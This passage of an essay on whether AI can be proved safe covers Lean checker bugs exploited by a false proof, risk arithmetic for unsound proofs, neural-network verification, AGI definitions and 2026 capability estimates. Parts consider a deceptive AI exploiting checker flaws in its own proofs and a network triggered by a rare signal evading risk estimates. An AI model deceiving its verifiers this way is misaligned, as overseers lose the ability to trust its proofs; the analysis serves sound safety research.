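The Collatz episode shows that a second checker cannot be relied on to catch a false proof when somebody is trying to cheat. Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs, did not have the flaw that Kumar had found in the official kernel, but Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* records that Nanoda also accepted the false disproof. According to Lean, Kumar had exploited a second, unrelated bug in Nanoda, which its developers had only just fixed. Someone who knows a flaw in each checker may be able to write one false proof that they all accept.

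Extra checkers still make cheating harder, because an attacker has to find a flaw in every one, and fixing any of those flaws blocks the attack. Lean warns that some of the summer's kernel bugs could get past comparator unless people also used an outside checker such as Nanoda. Developers have kept writing new checkers. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* lists results for a kernel written from scratch, which gave no wrong verdicts on a shared set of tests but failed to reach a verdict on a few. The kernel accepted all of Mathlib in about 37 minutes, so rechecking a very large body of proofs with another checker can be quick.

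Checkers offer the best protection when they share as little as possible, because two programs may contain the same mistake if both authors worked from the same faulty description of Lean's logic. Making a checker simpler also helps, since it leaves less code to trust. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, including the kind involved in the Collatz flaw, whereas proof assistants in the HOL family construct such types outside the kernel from a few basic principles. Simplicity doesn't guarantee correctness, though, and Machine Logic notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

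People can also inspect the proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* points out that anyone who reviewed Kumar's disproof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat. Its author has nevertheless bet that within a year a false proof of this kind will survive scrutiny by both AI systems and people. Getting a false proof past reviewers would be easier if it were 13 million lines long than if it were short.

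### Who verifies the verifier?

Roman Yampolskiy argues that we can never completely remove problems of this kind. A proof needs a verifier, such as a mathematician, a community of experts or a program, and any verifier can make mistakes. To rule out mistakes in the first verifier, we need a second, which then needs a third, and so on. A verifier that checks itself doesn't help, because a faulty one might approve its own faults. He concludes that we can have different degrees of confidence in a proof, but never certainty.

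That conclusion is correct, but doubt can shrink sharply from one level to the next. A kernel of a few thousand lines can check a proof of 13 million lines. Experts can read the whole kernel, and every proof it checks is also a small test of it.

Engineers can also verify the checker itself. Kumar helped write Candle, a proof assistant whose creators proved in HOL4 that it accepts only valid theorems. Because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, they needed an assumption stronger than Candle's own logic to show that everything Candle proves is true, like the large cardinal that Fallenstein and Kumar used. The proof also depends on HOL4's kernel and the computer it runs on working correctly.

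The regress therefore doesn't refute the sixth premise if "deserves trust" means a very low chance of error. It would defeat a demand for certainty, which Yudkowsky never made. The important question is how the remaining doubt affects the risk.

### What the remaining doubt does to the risk

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked this out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. A safety argument may put the risk at one in a billion, but the argument itself may be wrong. For a safety proof, their formula becomes:

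P(unsafe) = P(unsafe | proof sound) × P(sound) + P(unsafe | proof unsound) × P(unsound)

The upright bar means "given that". A sound proof here is one whose whole trusted base is correct, including the specification and the world model. Suppose that a sound proof would leave a one in a billion chance of disaster. The overall risk then depends almost entirely on the second half of the formula:

| Chance that the proof is unsound | Chance of disaster if it is | Overall chance of disaster |
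|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.0005% |

Even the last figure is 5,000 times the risk that the proof itself allows. Strengthening the theorem from one in a billion to one in a trillion would make no visible difference to any row. Making an error in the trusted base less likely, or limiting the damage it could do, would help more. The difference between the second and third rows shows the value of safeguards that don't depend on the proof, such as monitoring or a way to shut the system down. If they prevent nine in ten of the disasters that would follow from an unsound proof, the overall risk falls by nine-tenths.

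The formula also shows how much the checker matters. Suppose the chance of a serious error is one in 10,000 for the checker, one in 1,000 for the hardware, one in ten for the world model and one in five for the specification. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 28%, and a perfect checker would lower that chance by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. These numbers are only illustrative, but for a superintelligence the specification and the world model are likely to be by far the weakest parts.

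The result changes if the machine writes the proof and is trying to deceive people, because it could exploit any flaw it can find in the checker, however unlikely an honest author would be to run into it. If there is a 50% chance of such a flaw, and the other numbers stay the same, the chance that something in the trusted base fails rises from 28% to about 64%.

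## Proofs about trained neural networks

The program that runs a neural network is short. It multiplies, adds and compares numbers in a fixed order, and engineers could verify it like any other software. The network's abilities depend mostly on its weights, the numbers that the program multiplies by. No engineer chooses these weights. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples.

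The team that verified seL4 had designed the kernel and knew why each part worked, which helped them find the invariants for their proof. Nobody understands a newly trained network this well. Two training runs can produce networks that perform equally well but have very different weights, so an explanation of one may not fit the other. A verifier usually has only the network's arithmetic to work with. Trained networks are therefore a hard test of the fifth premise, that engineers can verify a system of the size needed.

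### A network with two neurons

A common kind of artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Engineers call this function ReLU, and relu(z) = max(z, 0). Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons, a and b:

a = relu(x₁ + x₂)

b = relu(x₁ − x₂)

f = a − b

Suppose we want to prove that the output, f, is never negative. A quick method is to track the lowest and highest value that each part can take:

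1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so a does too.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so b lies between 0 and 1.
3. Therefore f lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

These interval bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. For f to be −1, a must be 0, which requires both inputs to be 0, and b must be 1, which requires x₁ to be 1. The method allows this impossible combination because it treats the neurons separately, although they share their inputs.

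Splitting the problem into two cases gives a proof:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then b = x₁ − x₂, so f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is never negative.
- If x₁ < x₂, then b = 0, so f = x₁ + x₂, which is never negative either.

Within each case, the network is a linear formula. But every neuron that can switch between zero and a positive output may double the number of cases, so n such neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a practical verifier can examine only a tiny fraction of them individually.

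### The ACAS Xu networks

Early verifiers could handle only 10 to 20 such neurons. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented one that could handle 300 and tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The prototype had looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Engineers worried that the table might be too large for aircraft hardware, so they replaced it with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network receives five measurements, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

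Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. It starts from the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving sets of linear inequalities, and at first allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then repairs these inconsistencies one by one, and splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same neuron five times. If it rules out a violation in every case, the property holds. Reluplex often had to split on only about a tenth of the neurons.

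One property was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks in under eight hours, using about 52,000 splits in all. It took more than four and a half days to prove a property about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks, and ran out of time on four more.

Reluplex also found a situation where one network's advice differed from the table's, a fault the engineers planned to correct by retraining. Another property failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the researchers later decided the networks' behaviour was acceptable, which meant the specification was wrong.

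These theorems cover only the advice the network gives, so proving that the aircraft stay apart would also require a model of how they move. Katz and colleagues add that their program rounds numbers as it calculates, so its results aren't strictly guaranteed.

They also showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but every known method of finding one takes exponentially long in the worst case. For a set of test problems in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Edoardo Manino turned logic puzzles into networks, so that a puzzle has a solution exactly when some permitted input makes the network's output reach 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.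 Like Rice's theorem, the NP-completeness result is about a whole class rather than each member of it, so designers may still be able to choose a network that is easy to verify.

### What verifiers could prove by 2026

Researchers have compared their verification tools at VNN-COMP every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 30 sets. That year, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with about two minutes allowed for each, whereas in 2017 some of these problems took days and others never finished.

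The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Instead of fixed intervals, it uses straight lines to bound each neuron's output, which keeps some of the connection between neurons. In the two-neuron network, b is never more than (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Therefore

f ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2

and f is at least −0.5. This is better than −1 but still doesn't prove the claim, so the tool would go on to split cases, which it does in large batches on a graphics processor.

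Vibecheck came second with 97% of the winner's score. Its creators built it in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million weights. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for this network. Each property is that the network's label for one photograph stays the same under small changes to the image, which may affect a single pixel or all of them. Researchers call this local robustness. It is popular because it can be stated without a mathematical definition of what, for example, a cat looks like. But proving it doesn't show that the original label was right, and each new photograph needs a new proof.

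Transformers, the kind of network used in today's language models, are harder to verify for their size because they contain more complicated operations than ReLU. The competition included two very small image-classifying transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 weights. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 robustness properties for them. Its developers had proposed these problems and left out the easiest ones. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. That result is hard to trust because the problem set contained few known false properties that could expose a faulty tool, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

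AI companies seldom publish the size of their leading models, but OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion weights in 2020, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGG16 and more than two million times as many as the small transformers. Memory is one obstacle to verifying models this large. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin's *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), standard verifiers have to hold the weights and the coefficients of their bounds on a single processor. The paper adapts methods from the training of large models to spread this data over several processors, which makes room for bigger networks but does not reduce the number of cases. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa's review of 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025, found that scaling to large, complex models was still unsolved and lists language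 models as a subject for future research.

The properties also fall far short of friendliness. The competition's problems that come closest to a chatbot involve sentence filters, one of which recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns the sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights then classifies them. The best tools proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produces its input.

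Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One network in the competition that was trained this way labels 83.5% of a standard set of small images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that 66.0% are labelled correctly and keep that label under very slight changes to the image. For a network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

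The verifiers also need checking. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Many tools also model the network with exact real numbers, but the network runs with rounded ones, so a result very close to a boundary may not hold for the running program. The long-term goal of Ladner and colleagues is for every tool to produce a proof that others can check, as Lean users already do.

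### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

A proof can be much shorter if someone first works out how the network does its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 151 tiny transformers, each trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average.

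There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, few enough to try them all. To find a shorter proof, the researchers studied the weights of one network and confirmed that the others worked the same way. The network gives each input number a score called attention, which grows about 3.4-fold when the number goes up by one. It then copies the highest-scoring numbers to its output, so the output is normally the largest number. The order of the numbers has little effect.

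A proof can use this explanation to check only inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It uses the worst case for everything else, including the order of the numbers. There are at most 64³ such combinations, or about 262,000. Other proofs simplify the network further.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
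| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Simplify further, with careful error bounds | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Simplify further, with cruder error bounds | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Checking three different numbers takes about four million times less work than trying every input and still gives a strong guarantee. Across 102 kinds of proof, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to judge any explanation of how a network works. Wilson Wu and colleagues later applied the method to networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

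An average accuracy of 95.3% still allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs. That would be far too weak a guarantee for a property such as never taking a catastrophic action.

The main obstacle to stronger guarantees is the part of the network that nobody can explain. Gross and colleagues call its effects "structureless" errors, because they look like random noise. Suppose 100 parts of a network each add an unexplained error of 0.1, either up or down. If the directions are random and independent, the total will typically be about 1, because most of the errors cancel. But a proof has to allow for all the errors going in the same direction, for a total of 10. If the right answer normally scores 5 higher than the next best, the network will almost never make a mistake, but the proof can't show this. Larger networks have more parts, so the gap between the typical and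 the worst case is likely to grow.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses weaker evidence to cover a much larger network. It tests whether GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million weights, keeps the same prediction for the next word or piece of a word when the numbers representing its input change slightly. The method estimates how far the output could move and multiplies that estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, some verdicts were wrong. With a factor of 2, none were wrong in 450 trials across GPT-2 and a smaller model, but the headline success rate fell from 54% to 40%. The result is not a strict proof because the researchers chose the factor by testing it.

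### Estimates instead of bounds

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, studies what people can conclude about a network without assuming that its errors combine in the worst way. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a "heuristic estimator", a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it, and returns a best guess of its value. The estimator treats two quantities as independent by default, and revises its guess when given an argument that they are related.

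The two-neuron network shows how this could work. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that we want the probability that f is negative, or in other words that a is less than b. For any t between 0 and 1, the chance that a is below t is t²/2, and the probability density of b at t is 1 − t. If a and b were independent, the answer would be

∫₀¹ (1 − t) × t²/2 dt = 1/24

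or about 4%. Somebody then points out that x₁ + x₂ is never less than x₁ − x₂, and the estimate falls to zero, which is correct. For a large network, nobody could list every such connection, but an estimate would still be available at each stage and should improve as people find more of them.

This could help with risks too small to measure by testing, such as the one-in-100-billion risk in Yudkowsky's compounding argument. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, also of the Center, tried to estimate how often small language models produce very rare outputs. Extrapolating from the models' internal activity worked better than plain sampling, but searching for inputs that cause the rare outputs worked better still.

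The main difficulty is designing an estimator that takes good arguments into account without being misled by a biased selection of them. A developer who wanted a model to look safe could list only the connections that lower the estimated risk. The assumption of independence is also least reliable in the most dangerous cases. If a network has learned to behave badly in response to a rare signal, many of its neurons will act together when the signal appears, and a risk estimate that treats them as independent could be far too low.

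Some verification tools use statistics instead. NNV, a tool in the 2026 competition, includes a method called conformal prediction, which scales better to large networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. The guarantee assumes that future inputs resemble those in the sample.

### Learned certificates

When a network controls a physical system, engineers can train another network to supply the invariant for a safety proof. This second network is a certificate, which assigns a number to every state of the system. For the thermostat, a suitable certificate would be B(T) = 23 − T, where T is the temperature. The verifier then checks two conditions:

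1. Every state in which B is positive obeys the safety rule.
2. From every such state, the controller's next action leads to another state in which B is positive.

If both hold, "B is positive" is an invariant, so a system that starts in one of these states stays safe forever. Like a proof, the certificate can be checked without trusting whatever produced it.

The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all of them, proving six and refuting six. Another 80 problems concerned certificates that a controller brings a simulated drone to a stable state. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12, while no other tool proved any.

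These systems are tiny, and the work of verification can grow very quickly with the number of variables. If a verifier had to divide each variable's range into ten parts, six variables would give a million regions, and 100 variables would give 10¹⁰⁰. A certificate also depends on a model of the surroundings. In the drone problems, that model is a small neural network that approximates how a drone moves, so the theorems are about the approximation. For an AI system that acts by giving people advice, nobody knows which variables would describe the state of the world well enough to build a certificate.

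### Turning networks into code

Engineers could also extract what a network has learned, write it as an ordinary program and discard the network. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and colleagues described a method called MIPS that does this automatically for simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers:

1. It trains a small recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and keeps a record of what it has read in its internal state.
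2. It looks for a way to represent that state with whole numbers, which turns the network into a table of states and the moves between them.
3. It searches for a simple formula that reproduces the table, and writes the formula in Python.

MIPS produced a working program for 32 of 62 tasks. Engineers can try to verify such a program with the methods they use for other code. They don't have to prove that it matches the network, since they will run the program instead of the network.

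This works only if there is a reasonably short program for the task. There is one for adding binary numbers, but there may be none for recognising a pedestrian or giving medical advice. A program that captured everything a large language model can do might be as long as the model's list of weights and just as hard to understand. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) pursues a similar idea for language models. The simpler form there is a weighted automaton, a state machine that attaches a number to each move between states.

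Extraction may no longer be necessary for tasks that people can specify exactly, because AI agents can now write a program and its proof directly. The agents' own networks remain unverified, however.

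## Whether a general system can be built without a proof

AI companies can run a neural network without verifying it, and they train, test and deploy networks about which they can prove very little. Whether people can build a general system, one that does most kinds of intellectual work people do, is therefore a separate question from whether they can prove it safe. By late 2026 they had come so close to building one that the answer depended mostly on what counts as general.

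### What counts as general

Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. It doesn't count physical tasks or how a system works inside, but it does require a general system to be able to learn new skills.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
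|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | Top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | Top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A general system has to meet a level's standard on most tasks, and it may do much better on some. From level 2 up, the system is compared with people who have the relevant skill, so an AI's written English is compared only with that of literate, fluent speakers. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is closest to most earlier definitions of AGI. But in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that chatbots were already AGI because they could do so many different things. Morris and colleagues replied that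 breadth isn't enough if the system is unreliable at the tasks it covers.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) divide generality into several levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the earlier scheme treats every system as either narrow or general.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. It follows a standard theory from psychological testing to divide human cognition into ten abilities, each worth up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored 0% for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experiences.

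GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics because the test covers only what an educated adult can do, so a later model that proves a famous conjecture gets no extra credit. A model with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90%, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would have a kind of amnesia.

"A Definition of AGI" also distinguishes AGI from two other kinds of AI. "Recursive AI" could do all the research and development needed to build better AI without human input. "Self-sustaining AI" could run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. An AI could match a well-educated adult without being either, so a general system need not be self-contained.

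In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They list ten mental faculties, including attention, reasoning and social cognition. They expect a system that beats the median person in all ten to do well in many real situations. Most people would not meet this standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. The true share is larger because people who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others.

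The definitions also differ on whether to count tools. A model that can't form lasting memories can reread a long record of its earlier work, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they hide real weaknesses. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools and any other AI systems it uses, although they admit that this resembles crediting a person with more intelligence for owning a calculator. Testing the whole system makes sense for judging whether it can do the work, but a system that passes only with outside help is not self-contained.

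### How general the models of late 2026 are

The most striking achievements are in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and had already helped solve long-open problems. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. But success in one field can't establish generality, as Deep Blue showed in chess.

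Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a wider range of work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he says it is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer.

In one test, Fable had to turn a small keyboard with a few lights into a games console. Mollick knew of no public instructions for doing this. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, figured out how to use its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games that worked on the first try.

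In another, Mollick asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had come up with the plan. But he stopped the test before the business opened, partly because he feared it would take customers' money without giving them good value, so the test didn't show whether Fable could run the business.

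The model's weaknesses were often in taste and judgement. When Mollick asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first version was accurate but dull, and the next was a childish game. Fable fixed each problem within minutes when Mollick pointed it out, but hadn't identified any of them without being told.

The research group Epoch AI ran a more systematic test on its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standard it applies to its staff (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, the best models were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

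When Epoch tested newer models in November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra remained at 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

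Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, despite a gap of 17 points between them on real work. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on benchmarks.

Models also perform unevenly across fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 for software, below Fable 5.1's 167. In November 2026, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues compared models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering.

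This evidence doesn't clearly settle whether the best models reach level 2. Epoch's staff are specialists, so a model could fall short of their standard and still outperform the median skilled adult. An 82% score is also not a percentile, and the missing 18% could be a few small corrections or the main point of an article. The best models probably reach level 2 on most work that people do at a computer. It is less clear that they can learn new skills in the way Morris and colleagues require. Fable worked out how to control an unfamiliar keyboard, but that doesn't show it would remember how a month later.

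Under Hendrycks and colleagues' stricter definition, a model without lasting memory fails however good it is at everything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) found that older models could also pass or fail depending on the definition. It is therefore unsurprising that people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's Greg Brockman announced in September that it had, while two months later Mollick thought a newer model was only close.

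### How fast they are improving

Epoch's results describe the models at one moment. METR, an independent AI evaluator, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how quickly its models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

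Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. The tasks also had clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

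METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, that help accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without it progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

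Two years of progress in one year is far slower than the takeoff of weeks or hours that Yudkowsky wanted a proof for. But the rate may keep rising. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Forecasts still differ by a decade or more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. In a debate later in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Bengio,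 Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its recent rate or speed up dramatically.

Patel became more optimistic about the pace partly because of AI's success in mathematics. Proof checkers let an AI practise on a huge number of problems, but nobody can check as easily whether a business will succeed or an article makes the right point. Patel's dates look more likely if skills learned on easily checked tasks carry over to work that is harder to check, and Epoch's results suggest that by late 2026 they had only partly done so. Patel and Erdil both forecast abilities well beyond what a general system needs, and neither forecast depends on anyone proving a system safe.

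### Which design came first

The leading models came from training on an enormous scale. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. In pretraining, a network learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for successful attempts at tasks, and alignment work is meant to make it behave as its developers intend. Bengio and colleagues write that models also improve when they use more computing power to work out an answer.

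Developers trained these systems, looked for bad behaviour and tried to train it away. No one derived the systems from a theory of safe design.

Fox and Sotala had predicted that systems built without such a theory would arrive first, but they were less accurate about what those systems would look like. Their example was OpenCog, a large and messy design that deliberately combined many different mental processes. A modern model relies much more on one trained network, and its developers did not design its abilities one by one.

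Supporters of the Singularity Institute thought a theory of friendliness would help them build general AI sooner than their rivals, whose designs they considered misguided. As Fox and Sotala understood this view, the rivals would succeed only when hardware became powerful enough for crude, nearly brute-force methods. Training at scale fits that description fairly well, so the supporters were partly right about how their rivals might succeed, but they seem to have underestimated how soon the hardware would be ready.

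The outcome is weaker evidence about how long MIRI's approach would have taken, because MIRI gave up the plan before it had a design. Nobody knows how long it would have taken to build a working machine from a finished theory.

### General ability from many services

All these definitions rate a single system, but a collection of narrower systems might also do most kinds of intellectual work. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this idea before modern AI agents existed. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues roughly as follows:

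1. People want AI to perform tasks, such as translating a document or designing a part. Each of these is a service with a limited purpose.
2. AI research also consists of tasks, so AI services can increasingly do it.
3. One of those services can be the development of new services. Whenever people need an ability that no existing service has, they can have a new service built.
4. The whole collection can therefore become as general as any single machine, and can keep improving, without any agent that rewrites itself.

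Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services". He gives language translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe. A translator may need to know a lot about the world, but its job is only to return a translation.

He also separates competence from learning. A person usually learns a skill and then uses it, whereas a company can train an AI model in one place and use it in another. GPT-5, which scored zero for memory storage, could not keep learning from its own experience. The ability to improve belonged to OpenAI rather than to any one machine, because the company could use its staff, computers and existing models to train a better successor.

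Drexler's argument is weaker if a single agent is more useful than separate services. Someone using separate services to start a business has to pass the market research to the service that sets prices, then pass the prices to the one that writes the advertisements. Every handover takes time and may lose information. If a project needs twenty handovers, each with a 2% chance of losing something essential, about a third of such projects will go wrong. An agent that does the whole job can keep track of the purpose and change its plan when something unexpected happens. Customers may therefore prefer the agent, even if separate services could do everything it can.

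The market in 2026 partly supports this objection. Drexler titled one chapter "AGI agents offer no compelling value", but OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra as an agent that can fill in forms, update customer records, do research, analyse scientific data and test software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the previous model.

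Drexler also expected competition to give people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. Mollick, however, let Fable choose which business to start, though he did not let the business open to customers.

In other ways, the use of AI agents resembles Drexler's picture, since general ability in practice often comes from many models working together, with a general one in charge. *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (Jozefiak, 2026) describes a personal set-up in which Fable directs smaller models that do the work. For the Auden course, Fable used separate agents to criticise the text and check its facts. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) gives an upper estimate of nearly two billion AI agents that could soon be running, assuming they use cheap models.

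However, these helpers may not be bounded services. A general model instructed to translate still has its other abilities, unlike a program built only to translate. Engineers can restrict the data and tools the model can reach, but this limits it only as long as the restrictions work.

The evidence from Anthropic fits Drexler's account of improvement better than the idea of a seed AI. AI appears to be speeding up the development of better AI, but through a company's research rather than one machine rewriting itself. An agent such as Fable depends on that company for its computers and next version, so it can be general without being self-contained.

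Drexler thought his model would reduce the problem of controlling general agents but not solve it. He warned that powerful AI services could also make dangerous agents easier to build.

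## What each answer implies for safety planning

Safety planners have to act before anyone knows whether a full proof of friendliness is possible for a self-contained superintelligence. Their best course also depends on whether general systems arrive before such a proof.

| | General systems come first | General systems do not come first |
|---|---|---|
| **A full proof is attainable** | Contain and limit the unproved systems, use them to help with the proof, and keep the limits until it is finished | Finish the proof and build only the proved design, with ordinary safeguards in case the trusted base contains an error |
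| **A full proof is not attainable** | Combine several imperfect safeguards, prove what can be proved about the parts, and decide what lesser evidence would justify going further | Use the time to improve safeguards, and decide whether to build a superintelligence at all |

The bottom right cell describes a world in which general systems don't arrive for a long time, since they can't arrive after a proof that nobody can ever finish. The Singularity Institute planned for the top right cell. By late 2026 the best models were so close to general systems that only the left column was still realistic.

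The answers in the two cells on the left imply similar work for the next few years, so planners can start without knowing whether a proof is attainable. They differ on when to lift the limits. If a proof is attainable, the limits can end when somebody finishes it. If it isn't, waiting for a proof means a permanent ban, and anyone who doesn't want one has to name a lower standard. It is better to choose that standard early, before a company has a finished model it wants to release.

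### The 10% and 40% comparison

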